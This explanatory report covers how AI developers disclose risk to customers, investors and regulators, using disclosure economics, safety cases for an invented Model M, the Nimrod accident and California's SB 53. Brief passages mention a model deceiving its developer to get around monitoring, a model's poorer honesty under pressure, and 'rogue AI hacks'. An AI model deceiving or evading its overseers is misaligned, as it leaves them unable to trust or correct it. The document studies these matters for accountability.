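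The public could not have made that comparison in August. The public sentence had no redaction bar or other sign that a fuller estimate existed, and readers could not have learned of it from the figures in the September card either. Outsiders learned of the difference only because Anthropic let METR read both versions and publish its findings. Companies that keep their private assessments to themselves may have larger gaps or no gaps at all.

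## Why developers describe one model differently to different readers

Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" was probably an innocent simplification. But a developer can gain when its customers, investors and regulators believe different things about a model. Economists have studied when a company in that position will tell the truth for more than forty years, and their answer depends mostly on whether readers can check the company's claims and on who else hears them.

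### Why disclosure should spread on its own

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the basic argument, which economists call unravelling, in 1981. Dranove and Jin's *Quality Disclosure and Certification: Theory and Practice* surveys the research that followed.

Suppose five developers put their models through the same safety test and score 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 out of 100. Publishing costs nothing, and readers can verify any published score. If all five stay silent, readers assume each model scored the average, 50, so the developer with 90 gains by publishing. The remaining four average 40, so the one with 70 also gains by publishing. The average of the silent developers then falls to 30, so the developer with 50 publishes, and then the one with 30 does too. Only the developer with 10 has nothing to gain by publishing, and readers can infer its low score from its silence.

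If markets worked like this, a law that made companies publish their results would add costs but no information. But Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the argument, and the market for frontier AI doesn't meet several of them. For example, safety has several dimensions. One model may refuse all requests about weapons and still obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, so two sensible buyers could rank the same models differently. Readers also can't verify most claims. Chaudhury could confirm only about a fifth of them from what developers had released, and a developer that really scored 90 gains little by publishing the score if a rival could invent the same number.

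### When silence pays

Publishing can also hurt a company, for example by helping a competitor. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that this kind of harm stops the unravelling partway. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and publishing hurts a company as much as losing 10 points would. Every company that scored below 20 then stays silent, and readers who understand this assume a silent company scored 10, the average for that group. A company that scored 15 would be left with the equivalent of 5 if it published, so it does better by staying silent. If the harm rises to 30 points, every company below 60 stays silent, and readers can't tell a company that scored 5 from one that scored 55.

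Readers in this example aren't fooled on average, so a company that doesn't yet know its score can expect to do better if it binds itself never to publish than if it stays free to choose. It can expect 42 points if it is free to choose and 50 if it is bound, because readers would then treat it as average and it would never pay the cost of publishing. Before its tests begin, a developer may therefore favor general silence, and it would regret this only if the results were good. This calculation leaves out what readers lose when nothing is published, such as the chance to avoid a dangerous product.

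A company may also stay silent because it has nothing to report. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) explains why managers might withhold facts that would be no use to a competitor. One reason is that outsiders don't know whether the managers have the information at all. Suppose again that publishing is free, but one company in ten hasn't run the test and can't prove it. Among 1,000 companies, the 100 untested ones would average 50 if tested. About 216 of the others would score below 24, with an average of 12. Together the two groups average 24, so any company that scored below 24 does better by staying silent, because outsiders can't tell it from an untested one. If half the companies hadn't tested, this would be true of any company that scored below about 41.

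Early users of Deep Research and Grok 4 couldn't tell whether the developers hadn't tested the products or hadn't published the results. But compulsory publication can discourage testing, as Dranove and Jin point out. A drug company that had to publish everything it learned about side effects might run fewer studies of them. A law that required AI developers to publish their results, but not to run tests, would reward developers that avoid testing.

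Developers can gain more from withholding bad news when readers are too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which one player held private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the other player to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when told nothing, unless they had repeated feedback.

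Even a moderate amount of misplaced trust gives some companies a reason to withhold their results. In the example with scores from 0 to 100, suppose publishing is free and every company has run the test, but half the readers assume a silent company would score 50. The other half correctly work out which companies are silent. Every company scoring below about 33 then gains by not publishing. Customers of AI developers seldom learn what a missing result would have shown, so they rarely get feedback that might make them warier. Dranove and Jin suspect that hospital patients, similarly, may go on believing their own doctors are above average when no scores are available.

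A developer with good results may hold back too, because publishing them this year creates an expectation that it will publish next year's, which might be worse. A company might keep its first system card vague for this reason.

### One statement to two audiences

Unravelling applies to facts that readers can check. Much of what a company tells people about an AI model is closer to what economists call cheap talk, claims that take no money or effort to make and that listeners can't verify. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, analyzed what happens when two audiences act on such claims.

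In a hypothetical example, a developer knows whether its new model is strong or weak. If customers believe the model is strong, their business is worth 3 to the developer if they are right, but only 1 if the model is weak, because disappointed customers soon leave. If regulators believe the model is strong, they examine it more closely, which costs the developer 2 whether or not they are right.

When the developer can talk to each audience privately, neither audience learns anything. Developers of strong and weak models alike tell customers "powerful", because they gain from it, and tell regulators "modest", because they save 2. Customers and regulators who understand these motives ignore what they hear. The position changes if the developer has to make one statement that both audiences will hear:

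| Developer's model | Gain from customers if it claims "powerful" | Loss from regulators | Net result of the public claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Weak | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Only the developer of a strong model now makes the claim, so both audiences can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. It works because the developer is tempted to lie to the two audiences in opposite directions. A firm is in the same position if it wants to seem rich to bond-rating agencies and poor to the union that negotiates its wages.

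The public statement is honest only when regulators' attention lowers the developer's payoff by between 1 and 3. If it lowered the payoff by only 0.5, the developer of a weak model would also claim that its model was powerful. If it lowered the payoff by 4, even the developer of a strong model would understate its model's power. Regulators can therefore make the statement unreliable by being too harsh as well as by being too lax.

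A developer might still prefer to say nothing definite. Suppose that, without a clear statement, customers buy anyway because they are afraid of missing out, and regulators leave the developer alone because they don't like to interfere without cause. By staying vague, the developer of a strong model gets 3 instead of the 1 it would get for honesty, and the developer of a weak model gets 1 instead of nothing. Farrell and Gibbons show that a speaker in this position may refuse to make a public statement but still be willing to make meaningless private ones. A launch post that calls a model both "our most powerful" and "our safest", without numbers, comes close to saying nothing definite, because customers and regulators can each take from it what they already believed.

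### When publicity makes a company less honest

One public statement isn't always better than two private ones. Suppose a developer has found a flaw in its model, and the regulator's specialists could help fix it. Their help would raise the developer's payoff by 2. A developer with a sound model has no reason to invent a flaw, because the needless attention would lower its payoff by 1. So both developers tell the regulator the truth in private.

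If customers also hear the admission, the developer with the flaw loses 5 in sales. Its net result is 2 − 5 = −3, so it keeps quiet. The regulator, which would have learned of the flaw in a private meeting, now learns nothing. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. They give the example of a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less frank if the person it describes will read it.

This is a good argument for confidential filings such as the EU's Model Report. Such a filing doesn't inform customers about the flaw, so it helps them less unless the regulator acts on what it has learned. Farrell and Gibbons also prove that a speaker with reason to be honest with each audience in private has reason to be honest when addressing both together. In their theory, publicity therefore does harm only if the company would mislead at least one audience in private, and here it would mislead its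 customers.

Applying any of this to AI developers is partly guesswork. The theory leaves out reputation and penalties for lying, and it allows each audience only two possible actions. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov tested such games in a laboratory. Players passed on more information in the games where theory allows for honest talk, and adding a second audience changed what the speaker communicated. More recently, in *Selective Disclosure, Expertise Acquisition and Price Informativeness*, Jorgensen, Li and Melumad (2022) remarked that research on disclosure had neglected whom companies choose to inform.

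Farrell and Gibbons offer one suggestive example from business. During the inflation of the 1970s, American companies could have cut their tax bills by switching to an accounting method that showed lower profits. Many were reluctant to switch, which puzzled economists. Investors saw the same profit figures as the tax authorities, and the companies wanted investors to see high profits.

An AI developer's documents are usually less private than the conversations in these examples. A regulator can read the launch post, and a customer can read the system card. But few customers will read a long risk report, so in practice it is nearly private. Mutual discipline works only if people read what the company tells others, or somebody reads it for them.

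### The pressures on an AI developer

Developers want a model to sound both capable and safe to help sales, and this pressure is strongest in the launch post. The people who write it gain nothing by mentioning that a score came from an unusual set-up. Business customers such as banks and hospitals may care more about a model's failures than its best results, so a developer may sound more careful in documents written for them than in the launch post.

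Investors pay more for shares in a company that seems to be ahead, but they may sue one that hid a serious problem, so a prospectus can include dangers that a launch post leaves out. Farrell and Gibbons discuss a firm whose public statements reach both investors and a possible competitor. If the firm needs the investors more than it fears the competitor, the competitor can learn something true. This may help explain why Anthropic announced in a share filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated research, even though competitors would also want to know.

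Competition can give developers a reason to withhold even good results. Anthropic cited other developers when it removed evidence from METR's assessment. Dranove and Jin explain that two competing companies may both withhold information, even if publishing is free, because an exact comparison would force them to compete harder on price. They also describe how all cigarette manufacturers were reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, although some cigarettes were less harmful than others, because the news would have reduced demand for every brand. AI developers could be in a similar position with any weakness that all their models share. Even the company with the mildest form of it might prefer that nobody discuss it.

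Fear of liability affects the wording of internal documents as well as public ones. If an engineer writes "we know this filter fails", a court may read that as proof that the company knew. A lawyer will therefore prefer "the filter may not be fully effective in all cases", which is harder to use against the company but also harder for a manager to act on. The same fear leads companies to include long lists of warnings in documents for investors, since a company that has warned of a danger is harder to accuse of hiding it.

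Security is a real reason to leave information out, but a company can also use it as an excuse. In Verrecchia's terms, readers don't know how much publishing would cost the company. A company with a cost of 2 can therefore withhold as much as if its cost were 30, and readers will think it is being prudent.

Developers also want a reputation for caution, which helps them recruit safety researchers and win officials' trust. This gives them some reason to describe risks at length.

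### Danger as a selling point

Critics accuse developers of taking this further and exaggerating the danger of their models for profit. A program that could bring down a power grid must be very capable, so a warning about it also works as an advertisement. The charge was already common in June 2023, when the journal *Nature* wrote that talk of AI destroying humanity "plays into the tech companies' agenda". *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI* quotes this along with similar statements from other critics, who thought such talk distracted from problems regulators could already address.

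*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI developers with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the scientific findings against smoking. They decided to call for more research in order to create doubt about a harm that was already happening. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies keep the public focused on harms that may happen later.

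*Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the charge about one of Anthropic's test results. Anthropic had tested how often its models could turn known bugs in a copy of the Firefox browser into a working attack. Claude Mythos fully succeeded 72% of the time, and the earlier Opus 4.6 about 1%. But the copy lacked some of Firefox's important defences, and Mythos nearly always used the same two bugs, which Firefox's makers had since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, the success rate fell to 4.4%. The essay also raises the possibility that Anthropic was publicising a model it wasn't ready to release to build excitement before it sold shares.

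The 72% figure is a good example of how a score can mislead when the test configuration is left out, but it is weaker evidence that Anthropic was exaggerating. Anthropic itself ran the test without the two bugs, and the essay mainly criticises an outside commentator, Rob Wiblin, for repeating the higher figure alone. The comparison between the two models is also reasonably sound, since Opus 4.6 scored only 1% even with the two bugs available. The 72% doesn't measure how often Mythos could break into an up-to-date browser with all its defences on.

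Defenders of the developers reply that concern about AI's dangers is older than the companies. *AI CEOs are not saying it's dangerous just to hype their...* points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing about the dangers of advanced AI well before DeepMind, the earliest of today's leading developers, existed. Several of the companies began as attempts to reduce those dangers. A commenter on *Against credulous AI hype* adds that companies don't commonly market a product by telling business customers it might be extremely dangerous, or by admitting to mistakes that outsiders would have struggled to find. If fear sold AI so well, one would expect every developer to use it, but Mark Zuckerberg, asked by an interviewer in 2016 whether fears of an AI takeover were valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical".

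The history shows that AI companies didn't invent the fear of AI, but it doesn't rule out that they use it. A reader's comment on *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* notes that a risk can be real and still be convenient for a chief executive to talk about. That convenience can also change over time. In the comments on *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a big tech conspiracy?*, one reader suggests that Sam Altman's conduct fits someone who stressed the danger while doing so brought OpenAI money and support, then played it down when that became more profitable. The article's author agrees that this is possible, but thinks AI companies no longer need such fears to attract investors and engineers.

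A company that talked about danger only to impress people would exaggerate warnings that advertise an ability, such as "Our model can break into computers," and hide failures that advertise nothing, such as "Our filter was off for eleven months." Anthropic disclosed both the missing filter and Mythos 5.1's poorer honesty under pressure, neither of which would attract many customers. Its public report in August also made its research speed-up look smaller than the private version did, the opposite of what one would expect from hype, although the company was a few months from selling shares. These disclosures don't show that every statement in every launch post is free of hype, and other developers may behave differently. A warning still deserves more suspicion when it is also a boast, particularly if the company leaves out the test conditions.

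### Differences that nobody planned

Many differences between documents arise without anyone intending them. Separate teams, with separate managers, often write the system card, the regulatory filing and the launch post. An evaluator wants exact results, a lawyer wants claims that can be defended, and a communications writer wants a post that people will read. If they all work from the same colleague's summary, an error in it may end up in all three documents, and a later correction may reach only one.

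Small losses of detail add up over several rewrites. Suppose a test result has seven important qualifiers, like those for the invented Model M, and passes through four rewrites. If each writer keeps each qualifier 90% of the time, any one qualifier has a 66% chance of reaching the final version, and the chance that all seven do is only about 5%. Real losses aren't independent, since a writer short of space may cut several qualifiers at once, but the example shows how easily fairly careful people can together produce a misleading sentence.

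Deadlines make this worse. A company may set its launch date in response to a rival, whether or not its tests will be finished by then. Staff then write the system card from whatever results exist, perhaps for a version of the model that engineers are still changing. Last-minute legal edits can also make documents inconsistent. A lawyer may change "failed" to "did not fully succeed" in the system card without ever seeing the risk report, where "failed" remains. A reader who compares the two documents will think that one of the writers has changed their mind about the model, when neither has.

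Such accidents can favour the company even if nobody intends it, because people check bad news more carefully than good news. Some published errors do make the company look worse, such as the probable copying error that lowered Grok 4.5's score in its revised card. But suppose a team makes ten mistakes that flatter its model and ten that make it look worse. The staff recheck the poor results closely and catch eight of the unflattering mistakes, but they catch only three of the flattering ones. The company then publishes seven flattering mistakes and two unflattering ones, and an outsider would reasonably suspect dishonesty even though there was none. To prevent this, the staff would have to recheck unexpectedly good scores as carefully as unexpectedly bad ones, even in the last days before a launch, when everyone would rather believe the good ones.

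## Safety cases as one argument for several readers

Separate teams would contradict each other by accident less often if they all drew on one checked set of claims. A safety case could provide that set. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other industries use safety cases to convince themselves and a regulator that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Because a safety case sets out which evidence supports which claim, a company can also use it to find which sentences in its other documents depend on a particular test.

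### The parts of a safety case

The top claim of a safety case is that the system is acceptably safe. The writers divide this claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence, such as a test result or a maintenance record, to support it directly. They explain why the evidence supports the claim, define ambiguous words, and list the assumptions they haven't proved. They also look for defeaters, which are facts that would undermine a claim even if all the evidence for it were accurate.

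The British military's manual on air safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, shows why safety claims need careful definitions. A typical top claim is that an aircraft is acceptably safe for a given operation in a given environment. The writers then have to define the aircraft (including any extra equipment), the acceptable level of risk, and the operations and environments covered. Sub-claims need the same care. A unit that trains pilots can't truthfully claim that "all aircrew are qualified", but it may be able to claim that "all aircrew are either qualified or under instruction by qualified instructors", which an inspector can check against training records.

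Two papers brought the method to frontier AI in 2024. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer and colleagues) concentrated on catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues) considered a broader range of hazards, such as help with making weapons. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since cited this work in their safety frameworks, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Stelling and colleagues list three arguments that safety cases typically use: the model is unable to cause the harm, safeguards would prevent it, or the model is unlikely to try.

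### A safety case for Model M

Suppose the company that makes the invented Model M wants to offer version 2.3 to the public in its chat app, and is worried that people will ask for help with chemical weapons. A small safety case might look like this:

| Label | Part | Content |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Top claim | Version 2.3 in the chat app is acceptably safe from misuse for chemical weapons: it gives harmful answers to fewer than 2% of such requests |
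| C2 | Sub-claim | With the filter on, the model gives harmful answers to fewer than 2% of requests that use known tricks |
| C3 | Sub-claim | The filter runs on every conversation in the app |
| C4 | Sub-claim | Staff block each new trick within two days of a report |
| E1 | Evidence for C2 | Test of 3 March: 300 single-message requests, no harmful answers, upper bound 1% |
| E2 | Evidence for C3 | Nightly check of the server logs |
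| E3 | Evidence for C4 | Records of the last 20 fixes, the slowest of which took 41 hours |
| A1 | Assumption behind C2 | The test requests resemble those that attackers send |
| D1 | Defeater, still open | Someone who spreads a request over several messages may get past the filter |

The three sub-claims cover different ways C1 could fail. C2 deals with tricks testers knew about in March, C3 with conversations that might never reach the filter, and C4 with tricks people discover later.

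D1 weakens the step from C2 to C1, because 300 single messages can't show what happens in a long conversation. The company could test longer conversations or narrow C1 to exclude them. It could also leave D1 unresolved and let the regulator decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Open defeaters are normal in a careful case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of them for a safety case about AI agents at a company called RobotCorp. The table lists one step in the argument, about whether two forms of oversight were equivalent, as withdrawn for lack of evidence. Another entry concerns the claim that RobotCorp has identified every remaining risk, which is open to doubt because long use of the agents might change how employees behave in unforeseeable ways. No further evidence or better argument would settle this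 doubt.

### Three documents from one case

The company can now write an account for engineers, another for regulators and a summary for the public, all from the same safety case. The last column shows which part of the case each sentence relies on.

| Sentence | Text | Relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer 1 | "On 3 March, version 2.3 gave no harmful answers to 300 single-message requests (upper bound 1%)." | E1 |
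| Engineer 2 | "If the nightly check finds an unfiltered conversation, alert the safety team." | C3, E2 |
| Engineer 3 | "Next, test requests that run over several messages." | D1 |
| Regulator 1 | "We judge version 2.3 acceptably safe from chemical-weapons misuse in the chat app, meaning that it gives harmful answers to fewer than 2% of such requests." | C1 |
| Regulator 2 | "It gave none in 300 single-message tests. The true rate could be as high as 1%, if our requests resemble real ones." | C2, E1, A1 |
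| Regulator 3 | "A nightly check confirms that the filter runs on every conversation." | C3, E2 |
| Regulator 4 | "The slowest of our last 20 fixes for a new trick took 41 hours." | C4, E3 |
| Regulator 5 | "We have not tested requests that run over several messages." | D1 |
| Public 1 | "In 300 tries, our chat app gave no harmful answers about chemical weapons." | E1 |
| Public 2 | "A filter checks every conversation in the app." | C3 |
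| Public 3 | "We have not yet tested what happens when someone keeps trying over several messages." | D1 |

The engineers get instructions, and the regulator gets the limit, the upper bound and the assumption behind them. The public summary leaves these out, but none of its sentences is broader than the claim or evidence it relies on. If an executive wanted to add "Model M is safe", the communications staff would find no claim to support it, because C1 covers only one kind of harm in one app.

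### When a test or a safeguard changes

In April the company replaces version 2.3 with version 2.4 and runs the test again. The testers get two harmful answers in 300 attempts. The rate is only 0.7%, but the 95% upper bound is now about 2.1%, just over the company's limit. C2 is therefore no longer supported, and neither is C1. The table shows the effect of this change and two others.

| Change | Effect on the case | Sentences to revise |
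|---|---|---|
| Version 2.4 gives two harmful answers in 300 attempts | E1 changes; C2 and C1 lose their support | Engineer 1, Regulator 1, Regulator 2, Public 1 |
| The company turns the filter off for approved researchers | C3 becomes false; C1 must exclude those accounts or gain a new sub-claim about them | Engineer 2, Regulator 1, Regulator 3, Public 2 |
| Testers try requests over several messages and get no harmful answers | New evidence answers D1, within the limits of that test | Engineer 3, Regulator 5, Public 3 |

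Some of these revisions are simple. Public 1 can become "In 300 tries, our chat app gave two harmful answers about chemical weapons." But the company has to withdraw Regulator 1 until it has improved the model or the filter, because rewording can't restore the missing support.

Contractor conversations at Anthropic went unfiltered for eleven months, which shows why C3 needs its own evidence. A nightly check like E2, run on every system that used the models, could have found the gap much sooner.

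The company should also publish a dated list of changes with the reason for each. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened commitments in their safety frameworks without a clear justification. Without such a list, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker promise. With numbered claims, an entry can be as short as "17 April: withdrew C1 because version 2.4 exceeded the limit in E1."

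### Tracing claims in a real system card

Model M's case is tiny. In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues (2026) examined how the claims fit together in a real system card, which OpenAI published in August 2025. They found 74 claims, but the card didn't clearly set out the requirements these claims were supposed to meet, so the researchers inferred 22 requirements from the text.

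The support was uneven. Twenty-nine claims related to chemical and biological abilities, but only one supported the requirement that GPT-5 be fair. The card gave scores on a bias test without defining fairness. For another requirement, on users who become emotionally dependent on the model, the card described an intention to do research but gave no results.

Many of the claims also supported more than one requirement. Seven each supported the same eight, and Khuu and colleagues calculate that a change to one claim could affect as many as ten requirements, nearly half the total. Safeguards accounted for half the evidence on chemical and biological risk. If OpenAI changed a filter, it might have to reconsider much of that argument, as well as any launch post or filing that repeated it.

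The 22 requirements are the researchers' own interpretation. Two annotators drew up the list and a third expert went through it with them, but at least one requirement looks wrong. They inferred that GPT-5 "shall maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope", although OpenAI's safety framework tracks self-improvement as a potential danger. OpenAI's staff could have made such guesswork unnecessary by writing down the requirements before they wrote the card.

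### Software that looks for contradictions

Companies could also use software to compare their documents, but documents with 2,000 sentences between them contain about 2 million possible pairs to compare. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that first picks out pairs of sentences that might conflict. A language model then rereads each pair with the sentences around it, since an exception in the next sentence often resolves an apparent contradiction.

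CLASH achieved F1 scores between 0.84 and 0.92 on personnel policies and contracts. An F1 score reaches 1 only when a tool finds every contradiction and raises no false alarms. In matched comparisons, an older method of comparing sentences and a language model given whole documents scored at most 0.34. However, the researchers themselves wrote the contradictions in the personnel policies, and real ones may be harder to find.

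When they ran the tool on unaltered documents, they confirmed three real contradictions in a university's regulations and two in a US Defense Department personnel manual. Nobody has a complete list of the contradictions in those documents, so this trial can't show how many the tool missed.

*LegalWiz* (2025), however, reports that contradictions between legal documents are much harder to detect than those within one document. The paper's best method had an F1 score of 0.71 on contradictions between documents. A simpler method found two-thirds of them, but only 16% of its alarms were correct, so a company using it would have to dismiss about five false alarms for each real contradiction it found.

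People who check claims by hand can also miss contradictions. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) examined a set of claims used in fact-checking research and found that 7.3% of those labeled "supported" conflicted with evidence elsewhere in Wikipedia. A checker who stops at the first supporting passage won't notice the conflict.

None of these tests used AI companies' safety documents, where error rates may differ. A contradiction detector would also miss most half-truths, since they don't contradict the fuller document.

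Numbered claims make checking easier for both software and people. The 11 sentences about Model M form 55 pairs, but a checker who knows which part of the case each sentence relies on needs to make only about 11 comparisons. For 2,000 sentences, the number of comparisons falls from 2 million to a few thousand. Comparing each sentence with the claim it relies on also shows when someone has widened "chemical weapons" to "weapons".

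### Starting before the launch

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that the frontier AI proposals use the term "safety case" but leave out its most important practice. In established industries, engineers begin the safety case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system. Much of the AI work instead produces an argument at launch, based largely on tests that found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced the risks while designing it. Tests, such as firing birds at an engine, are only part of the argument.

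Model M's case has this weakness because all its evidence concerns the finished product, and none concerns whether the company could have removed information about weapons from the training data. Feakins and colleagues give an example that divides the argument about each hazard into controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

The disagreement is partly about emphasis. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the rest of a system's life, and that Clymer and colleagues thought their method could extend to decisions about training. The example Feakins and colleagues give is itself a basic sketch rather than a case for a real product. But their criticism matters for consistency, because if nobody updates a case after launch, the company can't use it to work out what to change when version 2.4 arrives.

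### When a safety case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. The Nimrod had a safety case, but it contained serious errors, as *MASSC Issue 3* explains:

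| What the safety case stated | What was true |
|---|---|
| The area where the fire began had a system to detect and suppress fire | It had neither |
| The hot pipe was in use only when the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout flights |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 there was about one leak a fortnight |
| Insulation covered the hot pipes | It had gaps, was in poor condition in places, and left some sections bare |

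The people who flew and repaired the aircraft could have corrected some of these mistakes, but very few of them knew that the safety case existed. The full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at an office of the manufacturer, BAE Systems. Those who prepared the case assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

BAE Systems also gave the customer a misleading account of the work. It had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the critical fire hazard, according to the review's summary in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. At meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the work without reading any of the reports, which could have exposed the misleading presentation.

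In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) called safety cases "invaluable". He wanted them to be short and easy to understand, and he wanted operators and maintenance staff to play a major part in writing them. His inquiry also recommended calling them "risk cases", so that authors would concentrate on managing risk instead of assuming safety. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence later rejected risk cases.

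### Arguing for a fixed conclusion

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a more basic objection. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. People who have to argue for a conclusion tend to look for evidence in its favour and overlook evidence against it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. According to an engineer in The System Safety Mailing List's *NYTimes* (2014), Leveson has also suggested that regulators come to share the safety case writers' way of thinking instead of challenging it.

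Another engineer on the list, Peter Ladkin, asked why the people who approve designs in civil aviation don't suffer badly from the same bias. They may suffer from it more than he supposed, but his question is a fair reminder that other methods of approval also depend on human judgement. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic and cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of the bias.

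Habli and colleagues reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the idea that engineers write them only at the end of development. But they accept that confirmation bias is a credible danger and describe the evidence for the value of safety cases as poor. Researchers haven't shown that spending time and money on a safety case does more good than spending them on, for example, following detailed technical standards. Most other safety work lacks such evidence too, because its effects are very hard to measure.

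A company can reduce the bias by asking someone to argue the opposite conclusion. For Model M, that person would try to show that version 2.3 is not acceptably safe, and would probably begin with D1. This works only if the critic has enough time and access to find real weaknesses, and the company is willing to delay the launch over them.

### Errors that every document repeats

A shared set of claims can keep documents consistent, but it can't make the claims true. If BAE Systems had written a maintenance guide, a regulatory report and a press release from the Nimrod safety case, all three could have described the same non-existent fire-suppression system. Their agreement might have made the mistake more convincing, because a reader who finds a claim in three places may not realise that it came from one source.

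A company can also slant the argument before anyone writes the documents based on it. After two harmful answers in 300 attempts, Model M's testers would need only 13 more attempts without a harmful answer to bring the calculated upper bound back below 2%. If they kept testing until that happened, C2 would appear to be supported again, and every document would report a pass. But the calculation assumes that the testers didn't use the results to decide when to stop. The company could also raise its limit from 2% to 3%, and all its documents would still agree.

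A public summary can be selective even when every sentence in it is traceable. If the communications staff deleted Public 3, the two remaining sentences would still match the case. To catch this, someone has to go through each assumption and open defeater and ask which readers would decide differently if they knew about it. For example, a school choosing an app for its pupils might want to know that nobody had tested what happens when a teenager keeps asking.

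## What developers must tell regulators

The company behind Model M could delete Public 3, the sentence about untested long conversations, and its public summary would still be accurate, but the deletion might break the law, depending on where the company does business. California requires developers to describe the worst dangers of their models and bans misleading statements about them. New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. The European Union requires developers to provide much more evidence, but mostly in private.

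### What a developer files and publishes in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates. These companies must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models. For example, a developer might let an unreleased model write code for its successor. Customers never use that model, so a launch document may not mention it.

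All frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Few events qualify. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

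Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that a hack involving OpenAI fell outside SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake.

The public gets two documents. The first is the safety framework, which must cover ten topics, including thresholds, outside assessment and the security of unreleased models. The company reviews it at least once a year and must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. The second is a transparency report, due by the launch of each new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A smaller developer need only give basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses.

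SB 53 doesn't prescribe what a summary must contain. A summary that reads "With safeguards on, version 2.3 gave no harmful answers in chemical-weapons tests and is below our threshold" might well comply, even though it omits the sample size and doesn't define the threshold.

A developer that redacts these published documents must keep the full text, but SB 53 doesn't require it to send that text to anyone. Within the Office of Emergency Services, only staff with "a specific need to know" may read the filings on internal use.

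An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to tell the public more. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes that legislators made in response to the bill's opponents. They moved assessments of internal use from public documents to confidential summaries, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

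### What counts as misleading

A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its own framework. The ban covers statements of any kind, including launch posts, interviews and official filings.

The law makes an exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". An executive who sincerely believes a false claim but never asked the safety team about it meets the first condition but may not meet the second. The law doesn't define "materially" or specify who has to prove good faith. No court has settled either question yet, so the table gives likely answers for some invented statements about Model M.

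| What the company does | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Claims that Model M never helps with chemical weapons, knowing that it has | Very probably |
| Publishes "In 300 tries, our chat app gave no harmful answers about chemical weapons" and deletes Public 3 | Arguable: the sentence is accurate but may give a false impression of the protection |
| Claims to have followed its framework, because a manager assumed so without checking | Possibly: the belief was honest but perhaps not reasonable |
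| Claims that Model M gives accurate voting information, knowing that it doesn't | Probably not: this isn't a catastrophic risk, though consumer law may apply |
| Publishes nothing about long conversations or the 300 tries | Probably not: there is no statement to judge, though a reporting duty may apply |

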